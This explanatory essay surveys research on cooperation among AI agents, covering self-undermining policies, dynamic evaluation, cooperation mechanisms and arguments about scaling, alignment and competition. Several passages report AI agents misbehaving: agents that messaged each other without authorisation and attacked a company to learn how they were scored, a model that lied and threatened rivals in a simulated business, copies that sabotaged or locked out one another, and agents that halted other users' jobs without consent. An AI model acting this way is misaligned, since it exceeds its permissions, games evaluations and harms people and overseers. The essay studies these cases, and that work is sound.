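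*One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) found that a user simulator tends to respond in one typical way, and that agents trained against it learn narrow strategies that exploit this. Those strategies transferred poorly to other simulators and to real users. This supports part of the solipsism argument, although the strategies would transfer poorly even if real users never adapted, because real users already differ from the simulator.

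Training with simulated users can still help. In one set of tests in *MIMESIS* (2026), where GPT-5.6 played the user, agents averaged about 19 points before such training and 27 to 32 after it, depending on the method.

Developers have also begun to train models to work with other agents. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed this work up to May 2026 and judged the Kimi models of the Chinese company Moonshot to be the clearest public example. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell systems in which many agents work in parallel, but they don't disclose in their public documents whether they train models to coordinate.

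*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an orchestrator agent that learns to split a task among subagents. It is rewarded for solving the task and, early in training, gets smaller bonuses for creating subagents and for the subtasks they finish. On broad searches, this was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised a standard accuracy score from 72.8 to 79 per cent. But Moonshot's team froze the subagents during training and treated their outputs as "environmental observations". *E³-Orch* (2026) takes the same approach.

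The Kimi team froze the subagents for good practical reasons. If every agent learned at once, the team couldn't tell from a failed task which one had made the mistake, and each agent would be learning from partners whose behaviour kept changing. Freezing the subagents made training more stable, but it also removed the experience that Trivedi and colleagues consider essential. Because the subagents served the same goal as the orchestrator, none of the agents had to bargain either.

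Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor, is a clearer exception. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* (Schmid, 2026) reports that it learns from live use of Cursor's product. Programmers can change their habits as the model changes, so the feedback isn't fixed. But learning from live reactions doesn't guarantee good results. Social media companies have long adjusted their recommendations to what users click on, and Trivedi and colleagues count those systems among their main examples of harm.

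Hu and colleagues explain that in testing, the last stage of the pipeline, researchers prefer question-and-answer tests because they are quick and cheap to score. But a mathematics question doesn't adapt to the model's success the way a losing negotiator would. Measuring how often an agent succeeds in a simulated interaction takes many steps and repeated trials, and each trial costs far more than one question. Developers improve what they can measure, so this difference in cost also influences training.

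### Why good behaviour has no single label

Hu and colleagues list four abilities that a model needs among other agents:

- understanding, which covers other parties' beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions as well as shared norms;
- planning that takes account of what others intend and don't know;
- efficient communication, which they think long-winded reasoning models lack;
- adaptation when a partner does something unexpected.

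The list overlaps with Dafoe and colleagues' 2020 list, but planning and adaptation replace commitment and institutions. It therefore describes an agent that works well with others more than one that can be trusted to keep a bargain. Of the abilities listed, only reasoning about other minds has reasonably mature tests. In Hu and colleagues' own comparison of 41 models, scores improved far less on multi-agent tasks than on single-agent tasks.

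They also argue that standard training methods are poorly suited to teaching these abilities, because the right behaviour depends on the partner. In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, an agent whose partner cooperates until the agent defects, and then defects for good, earns 30 by always cooperating and 14 by always defecting. Against a partner who always defects, the agent earns nothing by always cooperating and 10 by always defecting. Against a partner who always cooperates, constant defection earns the agent 50 and the partner nothing, while constant cooperation earns each of them 30. A rater asked to mark the better first move would need to know which kind of partner the agent faces and whether the partner's welfare counts.

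Hu and colleagues overstate slightly when they claim that training on examples and on human feedback requires a single correct answer. A reward model scores an answer in its context, so it can give high scores to generosity towards a reliable partner and to caution towards a cheat, if the conversation shows which kind of partner it is. It is much worse at scoring behaviour whose value depends on how the partner will change later, because the conversation it scores doesn't include those changes.

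### When the world responds to the model

Trivedi and colleagues express their argument in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. The standard model of a decision problem, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R and a transition rule P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy π determines which action the agent takes in each state, and J(π) is the agent's expected total reward under that policy, with later rewards usually counting for less. The usual guarantees of reinforcement learning depend on P and R staying the same whatever policy the agent follows.

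After deployment, people, organisations and other AI systems observe the policy and change their behaviour. The same action then leads to different results, so P becomes P_π, a rule that depends on the policy itself. This makes the situation a Markov game, where each party has its own policy and reward. No policy is best regardless of the others, so game theorists look for equilibria instead. A frozen partner doesn't create this problem, because its replies, however sophisticated, can be part of a fixed P.

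The train-test-deploy gap is the difference between expected reward under the old rule and under the new one:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

Trivedi and colleagues illustrate the gap with an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Competing reservation systems make phantom bookings for their users, restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get dinner even though tables are empty.

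Suppose a town has 150 restaurant tables and 90 diners, and each diner has a booking agent. Dinner is worth 10 to a diner, or 11 if the agent holds two tables so that the diner can choose at the last minute. In the historical records, every diner books one table and 60 are left over, so a second booking leaves nobody without a table. An agent trained and tested on those records scores 10 for booking one table and 11 for booking two, so it learns to book two.

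All the other agents also learn to book two tables. After 75 diners, every table is taken. The remaining 15 diners get nothing, and 75 tables stand empty. The average value per diner is 75 × 11 ÷ 90, or about 9.2, less than the 10 they would get if every agent booked one table. If a third table added another point of value in the records, agents would learn to book three, and the average would fall further.

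| Tables booked per diner | Value in the records | Diners served | Empty tables | Value after deployment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 75 | 75 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 12 | 50 | 100 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

Every agent in this example does exactly what its user wants. None would gain by going back to one booking while the others make two, because it would be just as likely to arrive too late and would get 10 instead of 11 when it succeeded. A small trial wouldn't reveal the problem, since nobody goes without a table until more than 60 of the 90 agents book twice.

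The table also shows what Trivedi and colleagues call the self-undermining property, where the changes that most improve performance in training worsen performance after deployment. Moving from one table to two has a direct benefit of 1 if the other agents don't change. When the others also switch to two tables, their switch leaves the average diner about 1.8 worse off, for a net loss of about 0.8.

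### What the mathematics proves

Trivedi and colleagues prove that a policy will undermine itself if the patterns it exploits depend on other parties behaving as before, and if those parties' adaptations harm the party that deployed it. The proof assumes that the other parties respond in their own best interest and that their responses change smoothly as the policy changes. If the adaptations are strong enough, the harm outweighs the policy's direct benefit.

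The proof depends mostly on these conditions. Whether adaptation harms the deployer is often the question in dispute, and sometimes adaptation helps. Users learn to give an assistant clearer instructions, for example, and shops could rewrite their websites so that agents can read them. The proof also measures how aggressively a policy exploits old patterns by how strongly others respond, so it doesn't establish that more capable systems provoke stronger responses. Trivedi and colleagues argue separately that they do, because deeper exploitation gives others more reason to adapt.

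Algorithmic price-fixing, one of Trivedi and colleagues' recurring examples, doesn't meet the conditions. When rival pricing programs learn to keep prices high, each one's adaptation raises the others' profits at customers' expense. The example better fits another part of their argument, equilibrium selection risk, which they define as the loss of welfare when a newly deployed policy tips a group from one equilibrium into a worse one. Small details of timing or design may determine where the group ends up, and habits and infrastructure can make that equilibrium hard to leave.

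The evidence that the world adapts to AI systems is much stronger than the evidence about how often this has bad results. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps. Car insurers that set premiums by monitoring drivers can change how people drive, and so change the risks they are pricing. Spammers have adjusted to each change in search engines' ranking rules for decades. Most of these systems are much older than foundation models, and Trivedi and colleagues don't measure the gap for any deployed foundation model.

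The argument also doesn't show that a gap in performance implies a lack of cooperation. A fixed policy can still respond to its partner. For example, two players who follow the fixed rule "cooperate until the other defects" can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a model could learn that rule from a book. Fixed training data therefore don't rule out cooperative behaviour, though they give developers little evidence about whether a model has learned it or will keep to it with an unfamiliar partner. In the abstract listed by the conference, *Position* states both that a solipsistic superintelligence is "unlikely to be cooperative" and that it "cannot guarantee" cooperation. The argument supports the second claim better than the first.

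Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" in an unusually broad sense, to mean the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. This process may include competition between individuals. Hu and colleagues treat multi-agent intelligence as a set of abilities a model can have. If the broader definition is right, training those abilities into each model won't be enough, because the result will still depend on the combination of agents and rules the model operates in. The booking agents, for example, would not serve more diners by understanding one another better.

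### Could a better predictor solve the problem?

Trivedi and colleagues offer several replies to the objection that, if other people's reactions cause the trouble, a sufficiently capable model might simply predict them. On this view, interaction is a harder forecasting problem, and AI has solved many forecasting problems that once looked impossible.

Forecasting how other parties will behave is difficult partly because no historical record shows how people and firms behave when a new kind of system operates among them on a large scale. Forecasts also change what they forecast. A published prediction that an epidemic will spread may persuade people to stay at home, and a profitable pattern in share prices tends to disappear once traders know about it. Finally, the number of possible combinations of behaviour grows too fast to calculate. A forecaster can simplify by treating the other parties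 as fixed, but that brings back the original assumption.

These replies show that prediction is difficult, but they don't show that it always fails. An equilibrium is a forecast that can stay true after it is published, because nobody who believes it has a reason to act differently. For example, everyone can know that everyone else will drive on the left. Choosing between several equilibria is harder, for the same reasons that it is a problem in bargaining.

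The restaurant example suggests a simpler reply. A booking agent could foresee everything, including the 15 diners who will get nothing, and it would still book two tables, because that gives its user an expected 9.2 and booking one gives 8.3. Perfect foresight doesn't help because the agent can't change what the others do. It would need a way to reach an agreement with them or to help change the booking rules, which is roughly what Trivedi and colleagues mean by participation as opposed to prediction.

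They add that prediction would not be enough even if it worked, because people in an open society are entitled to contest decisions that affect them. A system that calculated everyone's reactions and steered them to the best result would take away their chance to object, to supply information that only they have, or to disagree about what "best" means. This is partly a claim about which solutions are acceptable, and someone who cares only about results could reject it. But people who consider an arrangement illegitimate also tend to resist it or work around it, and then it stops working.

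### Does the lack of a catastrophe count against the argument?

Trivedi and colleagues argue against waiting for AI systems to cause a catastrophic failure of coordination before changing how developers train models. No such failure has happened yet, but they say serious harm has already occurred. They cite research linking recommendation algorithms to political polarisation, pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high, and the Flash Crash of 2010, a brief collapse in American share prices in which automated trading played a part.

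These cases show that individually successful programs can do damage together. They are weaker evidence about foundation models, because specialised algorithms produced nearly all of them. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on language models settled on high prices without being told to collude, but the markets were simulated, so the experiments don't show that such agents cause catastrophes.

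Their other reply draws on the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change when its effects are hardest to foresee, and is entrenched by the time they are obvious. Present systems may just be too few or too weak to have caused a disaster, so the lack of one so far isn't proof of safety. But this argument doesn't show how likely the danger is or how much money developers should move from other safety work, and people could make it about almost any new technology.

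The number of interactions between agents is likely to grow quickly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) calls an increase in real-world interaction "imminent" and notes that today's institutions assume that oversight at human speed is sufficient. Trivedi and colleagues are similarly concerned that a company can change a model in days, while laws, skills and customs take months or years to catch up.

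### Tests, institutions and human skills

Hu and colleagues want developers to train models with many different partners, because no single partner can represent the variety of partners a model will meet. They concede that one large model is often a more efficient use of a fixed computing budget than several smaller ones. Trivedi and colleagues focus more on how developers test models and the setting in which they release them.

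An ordinary test draws its situations from a fixed distribution D. In a dynamic evaluation, the distribution D_π depends on the tested system, because the other parties learn from its behaviour and change their own. The score is then a property of the whole group. A booking agent that takes two tables would score 11 on a fixed test built from old records, but 9.2 among 89 agents that had learned to do the same. Several methods could produce a dynamic evaluation, but each has a weakness.

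| Method | Who adapts | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated societies | Software agents that learn alongside the tested system | Whether they respond as real people and firms would |
| Repeated sessions with people | Participants who return after an interval | Whether the sessions last long enough to show how people change |
| Adaptive attacks | Opponents that learn from each attempt | Whether they resemble real attackers |
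| Prediction markets | Traders whose results depend partly on the system's output | Whether their incentives match those in real use |
| Reanalysis of usage logs | Nobody, until researchers extend the method | Whether old logs represent conditions under a new system |

The results would be harder to interpret than an ordinary score. Testers have to decide how the other parties learn, how many layers of "what they think I think" to include, and which kind of equilibrium to measure. They also have to make scores comparable across groups of partners. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that no existing approach meets all these requirements.

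They next propose designing institutions together with the agents instead of adding rules after release. In the restaurant example, a charge of 2 for each unused table would reduce the value of double booking from 11 to 9, so every agent would do better with a single reservation. For AI markets, they suggest that developers could work out the rules for bidding, reputation and communication while the agents are still learning. They also want training standards to change as the model does, and cite a research system whose scoring criteria develop alongside the agent.

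Trivedi and colleagues' last proposal is to preserve people's ability to judge and act for themselves. They describe a hospital where junior radiologists learn from scans that an AI system has already marked, while senior ones lose practice reading scans unaided. Both groups then miss the errors that the system misses. The system also learns from doctors confirming its suggestions, and independent judgement gradually disappears. They therefore favour tools that offer options and leave the decision to a person. They also want developers to track what people can still do without the system, because a combined score for doctor and machine can stay high while the doctor's own skill declines.

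## The case that capability and alignment will bring cooperation

Training models among partners that adapt would be expensive, and it would be unnecessary if cooperation came as a by-product of work developers already do. People who expect this make four arguments, about general ability, alignment, the advantages of a single system, and competition.

### General ability

Models became better at coding and reasoning largely because developers scaled up their training, and the skills needed to deal with other agents may improve in the same way. Trivedi and colleagues, who reject this view, call it an "implicit bet" of current methods.

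Noam Brown, who led OpenAI's multi-agent team, accepts part of this case. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a June 2025 Latent Space interview, he compared today's AI systems to cavemen. People became far more capable through thousands of years of cooperating and competing, and he thinks AI systems could do the same by building a "civilisation" of their own. He prefers general methods that improve with more computing power to hand-made rules for teams of agents. But he expects the gains to come from long interaction among many AIs, so his view is closer to that of Hu and colleagues, who want to train varied populations together, than to the idea that a single model will learn to cooperate as it grows.

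Large teams of agents can now do very hard work together. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by proving that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof came about 88 hours after the company launched the first agents, and the agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours.

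These agents had one owner and one goal, so none could gain by hiding a useful result, and none had to guard against a partner breaking a promise. OpenAI's staff also did some of the coordinating. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups, moved agents over from other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, and used another AI tool to collect the groups' best ideas and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received such guidance.

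OpenAI doesn't compare the team with the same number of agents working alone, so it's hard to tell how much the messages helped. Anthropic made such a comparison for finding software vulnerabilities. A team of 45 agents running the Mythos Preview model found 266 vulnerabilities while producing 27 million tokens, or fragments of text. Separate agents found 21 while producing 6.5 million. But the separate agents had to look in the core code, and about half of the team's discoveries were outside it. Without those, the two methods were about equally efficient. They did find different vulnerabilities, with only 12 on both lists.

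Coordination is harder when agents depend on each other's work. *CooperBench* (2026) tested this on coding tasks with a shared goal. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 per cent of the time, about half as often as one agent doing all the work, according to the CooperBench documentation. Those models are more than a year old, and the gap may have narrowed since.

The scaling argument therefore looks fairly strong for agents that share a goal, and Hammond and colleagues also expect failures among such agents to fade. But teamwork on mathematics is poor evidence about mixed-motive interactions, where a more capable agent may only be better at getting its own way. In the earlier lawsuit example, half the disputes went to trial even though the defendant calculated perfectly.

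### Agents that gave up their own chances

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which tens of thousands of agents each had a task to complete alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and began working together without authorisation. Many went on to attack another company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published that August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others.

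Each of these experiments resembled a contribution to a public goods game, because one agent did the work and all the others could use the result. An agent that cared only about its own score would have left the experiments to others, but METR noticed no such free-riding.

However, many of the sacrifices were small. Several volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own tasks, and one reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing and can raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. If it gives up its own chance to do so, it loses 0.02 expected passes and the others gain 1 in total.

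Other agents gave in to pressure. One promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours until another agent urged it to keep its word. But the agent that invented one type of risky experiment cancelled its own when it judged the danger to its task too great. METR also used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack. It found that 97 wanted information about how their tasks were scored, and 21 wanted to help other agents or return favours.

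In i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin suggests three possible reasons for the self-sacrifice: developers train models to be agreeable, the text that models learn from has many examples of human solidarity, and some training rewards agents for a group's success. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a commentary for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to other agents. If so, the behaviour came from a particular kind of training and not from general ability, which fits the view that developers must train for cooperation. The agents ran on a few models from one company, so the incident doesn't show how they would treat a rival firm's agent.

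### Alignment

People rarely want the disasters that AI systems might cause together. If a network of automated firms ruined everyone, including its owners, the firms' AI systems would have failed those owners, and better alignment would be the remedy. Aligned systems would still disagree, but their disagreements would resemble those between people, who have long experience of settling them. Two rivals might even build a joint AI system whose first priority was to enforce their treaty.

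Alignment could remove some causes of conflict. In the lawsuit example, only the claimant knew whether the case was strong or weak. If the claimant's agent never lies, and the defendant knows this, an agent with a strong case will say so, and silence will reveal a weak one. The defendant can offer $70,000 to a claimant whose agent reports a strong case and $30,000 to one whose agent stays silent, and either claimant will accept. But this works only if owners can't make their agents lie and the other side can verify that.

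The argument also depends on whose interests the agents serve. Two agents that gave everyone's interests equal weight would have little to fight over, but a tenant is unlikely to hire a negotiator that cares just as much about the landlord. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma values the other's payoff at a fraction *w* of its own:

| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperating is better if |
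|---|---|---|---|
| The other cooperates | 3 + 3*w* | 5 | *w* is above 2/3 |
| The other defects | 5*w* | 1 + *w* | *w* is above 1/4 |

If *w* is below a quarter, both players defect as before. Between a quarter and two thirds, each does best by doing the opposite of the other, which turns the dilemma into a game of chicken. For cooperation to be the better choice whatever the other player does, *w* must be above two thirds, so an agent would need to care a great deal about its owner's counterpart.

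Agents with identical values can also fight if their instructions clash. Anthropic had three copies of the same model rewrite one program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other's work. With Mythos 5, one of its strongest models, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had locked the others out. In several runs, the copies held a contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up on their instructions. That is a sensible way to resolve conflicting instructions within one company, but a firm whose agent conceded a contract to a competitor this way might call it a failure of alignment.

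*alignment is not all you need* argues that a coordination problem would remain even if developers solved alignment perfectly. The argument holds for agents that serve different users, because they inherit their users' conflicts. It does not refute a more modest case for alignment, that agents with firm limits on lying and sabotage would have fewer and less damaging fights.

### One system instead of many

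If separate agents inherit their users' conflicts, a single system could serve all the users instead. Trivedi and colleagues associate this argument with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Many agents can collude, deadlock or race to the bottom, and are hard to oversee. Developers could check one well-aligned system more easily. In a more radical version of the argument, a powerful enough model could simulate any team's discussions internally, so teams are only a temporary workaround.

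There is good evidence that one agent often does better than several. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The users shared a computing budget, a queue for releasing software, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. Such situations are starting to arise in practice. Paliskara and colleagues mention a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add food to one cart. The table gives average results for two Anthropic models. The clinic figures are success rates, and the others are percentages of the best possible result.

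| Shared resource | Opus 5, single agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Release queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

With group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With the shared computing budget, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5 agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10 per cent did in teams of sixteen. Better organisation helped a lot. When Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with instructions to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users outperformed the single agent. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, although a single agent with the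 same instructions might have improved too.

Teams of agents may also behave worse. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) reported that when Anthropic simulated 12 consulting and software jobs, organisations of agents achieved better business results but scored lower on ethics.

All this supports using one system where a single owner or a trusted organiser controls the resource. In other settings, the system would still have to deal with conflicts between its users. The simulated researchers who shared a computing budget described only their deadlines and the consequences of missing them. Real researchers who knew that one agent was dividing the budget would have a reason to exaggerate, so private information would still be a problem. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers have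 mostly optimised models to satisfy one dominant user. Before a buyer and a seller would both trust the same system, they would have to agree on how it should weigh their interests, which is itself a bargaining problem.

Trivedi and colleagues reply that a single system still meets people, institutions and other companies' AI after release. That reply holds unless one system controls everything. They also argue that many systems are more resilient than one, because a lone system is a single point of failure. This is less convincing if the systems are copies of one model, because copies may think alike and all make the same mistake. When 30 agents using the same model started work on a game in one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 gave their version of the code the same name.

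### Competition

Users might also abandon agents that nobody wants to deal with, leaving the cooperative ones in use. In a well-known precedent, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments around 1980 in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The winner was Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Trivedi and colleagues accept that selection can produce cooperation, but only if agents meet repeatedly, can recognise each other, and can punish bad behaviour before too much damage accumulates.

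A simple model shows how these conditions interact. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners, and after each round there is a probability *p* of another. Partners cooperate with anyone not known to be a cheat. Whenever the agent cheats, there is a probability *r* that everybody finds out, and then every later partner defects against it. Otherwise, it carries on with a clean name. An agent that always cheats can expect a total of

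*V* = 5 + *p*[*r*/(1 − *p*) + (1 − *r*)*V*]

The 5 is its gain from cheating now. The terms in brackets are its prospects if there is another round, which are either 1 per round from then on or the chance to start again. An agent that always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good when

*r* ≥ (1 − *p*)/*p*

When *p* is 0.9, exposing one act of cheating in nine is enough. When *p* is 0.6, two in three must be exposed. Competition can therefore work even if some cheating is never exposed, provided agents expect to stay in the market for a long time. But Trivedi and colleagues note that many interactions between AI systems are anonymous or pass through intermediaries, and that an owner can retrain a system or deploy it through a shell company. All of this pushes *r* towards zero. They also mention recent work in which competition between groups led language models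 to cooperate, but the agents in that work played a repeated game with partners they could identify.

Reputation does not help when an agent's customers are satisfied and the harm falls on others. Diners in the restaurant example have no reason to give up an agent that books two tables, and sellers would be equally happy with agents that keep prices high. In the computing-budget tests by Paliskara and colleagues, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall than runs without it, so an organisation that chose agents by their results might well choose these agents.

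Competitive pressure during training can also backfire. Anderson describes how Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in a simulated vending business after Anthropic trained it to perform business tasks and resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left this training out of a later model.

The competition argument is strongest in markets where agents have lasting identities and public records. Somebody has to build those markets, and an owner whose agent profits from anonymity has no reason to help.

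## The case for changing the rules of interaction

A firm can choose how to train its agent, but it doesn't control the agents its own will meet. The people who run a marketplace don't control those agents either, but they decide which agents meet, what each can learn about the others, and which agreements are binding. Some researchers think these rules are the best place to intervene.

Emanuel Tewolde argues in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that moral instructions or training help only when owners and developers choose to use them, which nobody can assume in an open market. Owners may also drop an instruction to give up profit as they compete for better results. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare training an agent to teaching someone to drive, and changing the rules to building traffic lights and roundabouts. They think agents need both.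 *Institutional AI* (2026) puts more weight on the rules and proposes treating alignment mainly as a problem of governing groups of agents through monitoring, rewards, penalties and explicit norms.

### Four cooperation mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) studied four cooperation mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. All four leave players free to defect and add no value from outside, as a government subsidy for cooperators would. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), letting the players talk first doesn't help, because defecting still gives each player a higher payoff whatever they have said.

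When a game is repeated, a player can punish a partner's defection in later rounds. This can sustain cooperation if the next round counts at least half as much as the current one, as calculated earlier.

With reputation, players change partners after each round but can look up how a new partner has behaved. The calculation is the same if every later partner defects against known cheats. The difficulty is interpreting the record. Suppose Ana defects against Ben because he is a known cheat. If her next partner sees only that she defected, she looks like a cheat too. Including Ben's history in the record would clear her, but it would also give her partner more to interpret.

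Mediation lets players delegate their decision to a third party that has published its rule in advance. For example, a mediator might promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. If the other player doesn't delegate, the mediator defects, so delegating earns the same as defecting. A player therefore never does worse by delegating.

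A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players agree that a lone defector will pay the cooperator 3:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| First player defects | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. It earns 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 3 instead of 1 if the other defects. But both players have to sign, someone has to enforce the payment, and the payment has to be worth as much to the recipient as to the payer. Money can't always meet that last condition, for instance when one side would be giving up something of sentimental value.

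Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation. If every player prefers some outcome to an existing equilibrium of the game, each mechanism can make that outcome an equilibrium. Repetition and reputation also require that further rounds be likely enough. In the proof, everyone plays their part in the better outcome and returns to the old equilibrium if anybody deviates. This threat is believable because nobody gains by leaving the old equilibrium while the others are playing it.

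The theorem doesn't rule out mutual defection, which is still an equilibrium if players ignore each other's history, refuse to delegate and reject every contract. Experiments are needed to measure how often language models reach the better equilibrium.

### How well models use the mechanisms

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told every model to maximise its own points.

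The models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each set a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut the other by one. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to trust a partner with more money, and the partner can share the returns or keep them.

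Every model played every other, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions. In the tests of repetition and reputation, the models were shown the last three rounds and told there was an 80 per cent chance of another. In the tests of mediation and contracts, each player drafted a proposal, the players voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

The table puts all four games on one scale, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the score after simulated selection among the models.

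| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' histories | 0.227 | not measured |
| Reputation, own history only | 0.321 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected nearly all the time. Contracts recovered about 80 per cent of the possible gain, but the models didn't share it equally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because other models paid it. Claude, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes "overly nice", averaged 0.557.

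Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediation did well because they are easy to understand. One good draft is often enough, since the other players only need to recognise it. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Reputation requires each agent to interpret a history and guess what it implies, and longer histories made the results worse. Models even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, so a good record didn't earn the better treatment that a reputation system needs to work well.

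To simulate selection, the researchers started with equal numbers of each model and, over 1,000 steps, let those with above-average payoffs become more common. Without a mechanism, selection drove out GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it drove out models that used the mechanism badly, and cooperation became almost universal. Competition can therefore make agents more or less cooperative, depending on the rules. However, the simulation only changed the proportions of six existing models, so it couldn't produce a new agent designed to exploit a mechanism, as a determined competitor might.

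Tewolde also stresses that the study compared only one or two versions of each mechanism, and that other versions could change the ranking. The vote may explain some of the success of contracts and mediation, because it saved agents from having to choose among several similar proposals. The reputation systems gave agents no shared standard for judging when a defection was justified. The study ran each combination of models, game and mechanism only three times, so the averages are more reliable than any single result. Unlike a real court, the software carried out every contract perfectly and at no cost.

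### Cooperation between similar agents

Agents that think alike may have a reason to cooperate without any contract. If two players are certain to make the same choice, they will get 3 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, so both should cooperate. This argument is controversial. Evidential decision theorists accept it because a player's choice is good evidence of what the other will do. Causal decision theorists reject it because they consider only what the choice causes, and defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

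*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to players who are only partly alike. Suppose both players plan to cooperate, and one considers defecting. If the other will also switch with probability *b*, the first gets 1 with probability *b* and 5 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 5 − 4*b*. That is less than the 3 from cooperating when *b* is above one half.

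They then gave nine models a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent and had them play the prisoner's dilemma once. Six models always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a similarity of 80 per cent, its highest rate, but never cooperated at 100. The models mostly justified cooperation by their own interest, and hardly ever by the welfare of both players. Cooperation was much harder to achieve in games with more than two players.

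In practice, somebody has to measure similarity, but the models paid little attention to how it was measured. Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from a particular test, such as one on moral choices, personality or scientific knowledge, and the choice of test made little difference. Gemini and Claude responded to the score even when it came from comparing random coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised that this score was meaningless, but they still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when it was 100.

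The researchers also measured how similar the models' actual answers were on four of the tests, and gave the models these scores before they played. With scores from moral or personality questions, the models recovered about 72 per cent of the gain from cooperation. With scores from a very difficult knowledge test, on which their answers differed widely, they recovered almost none. When the models judged their similarity from each other's answers and reasoning, they greatly overestimated it on the knowledge test and cooperated more as a result. A rival could easily cheat these agents by presenting a false score.

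### What contracts cannot cover

A contract has a firmer basis than a similarity score, but it can only reward or punish what someone can verify. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas et al., 2026) uses this limit to argue that good rules won't be enough if agents care only about themselves. In its example, two firms' agents build software together. A contract can require each agent to contribute, but it may be impossible to prove how much effort either made.

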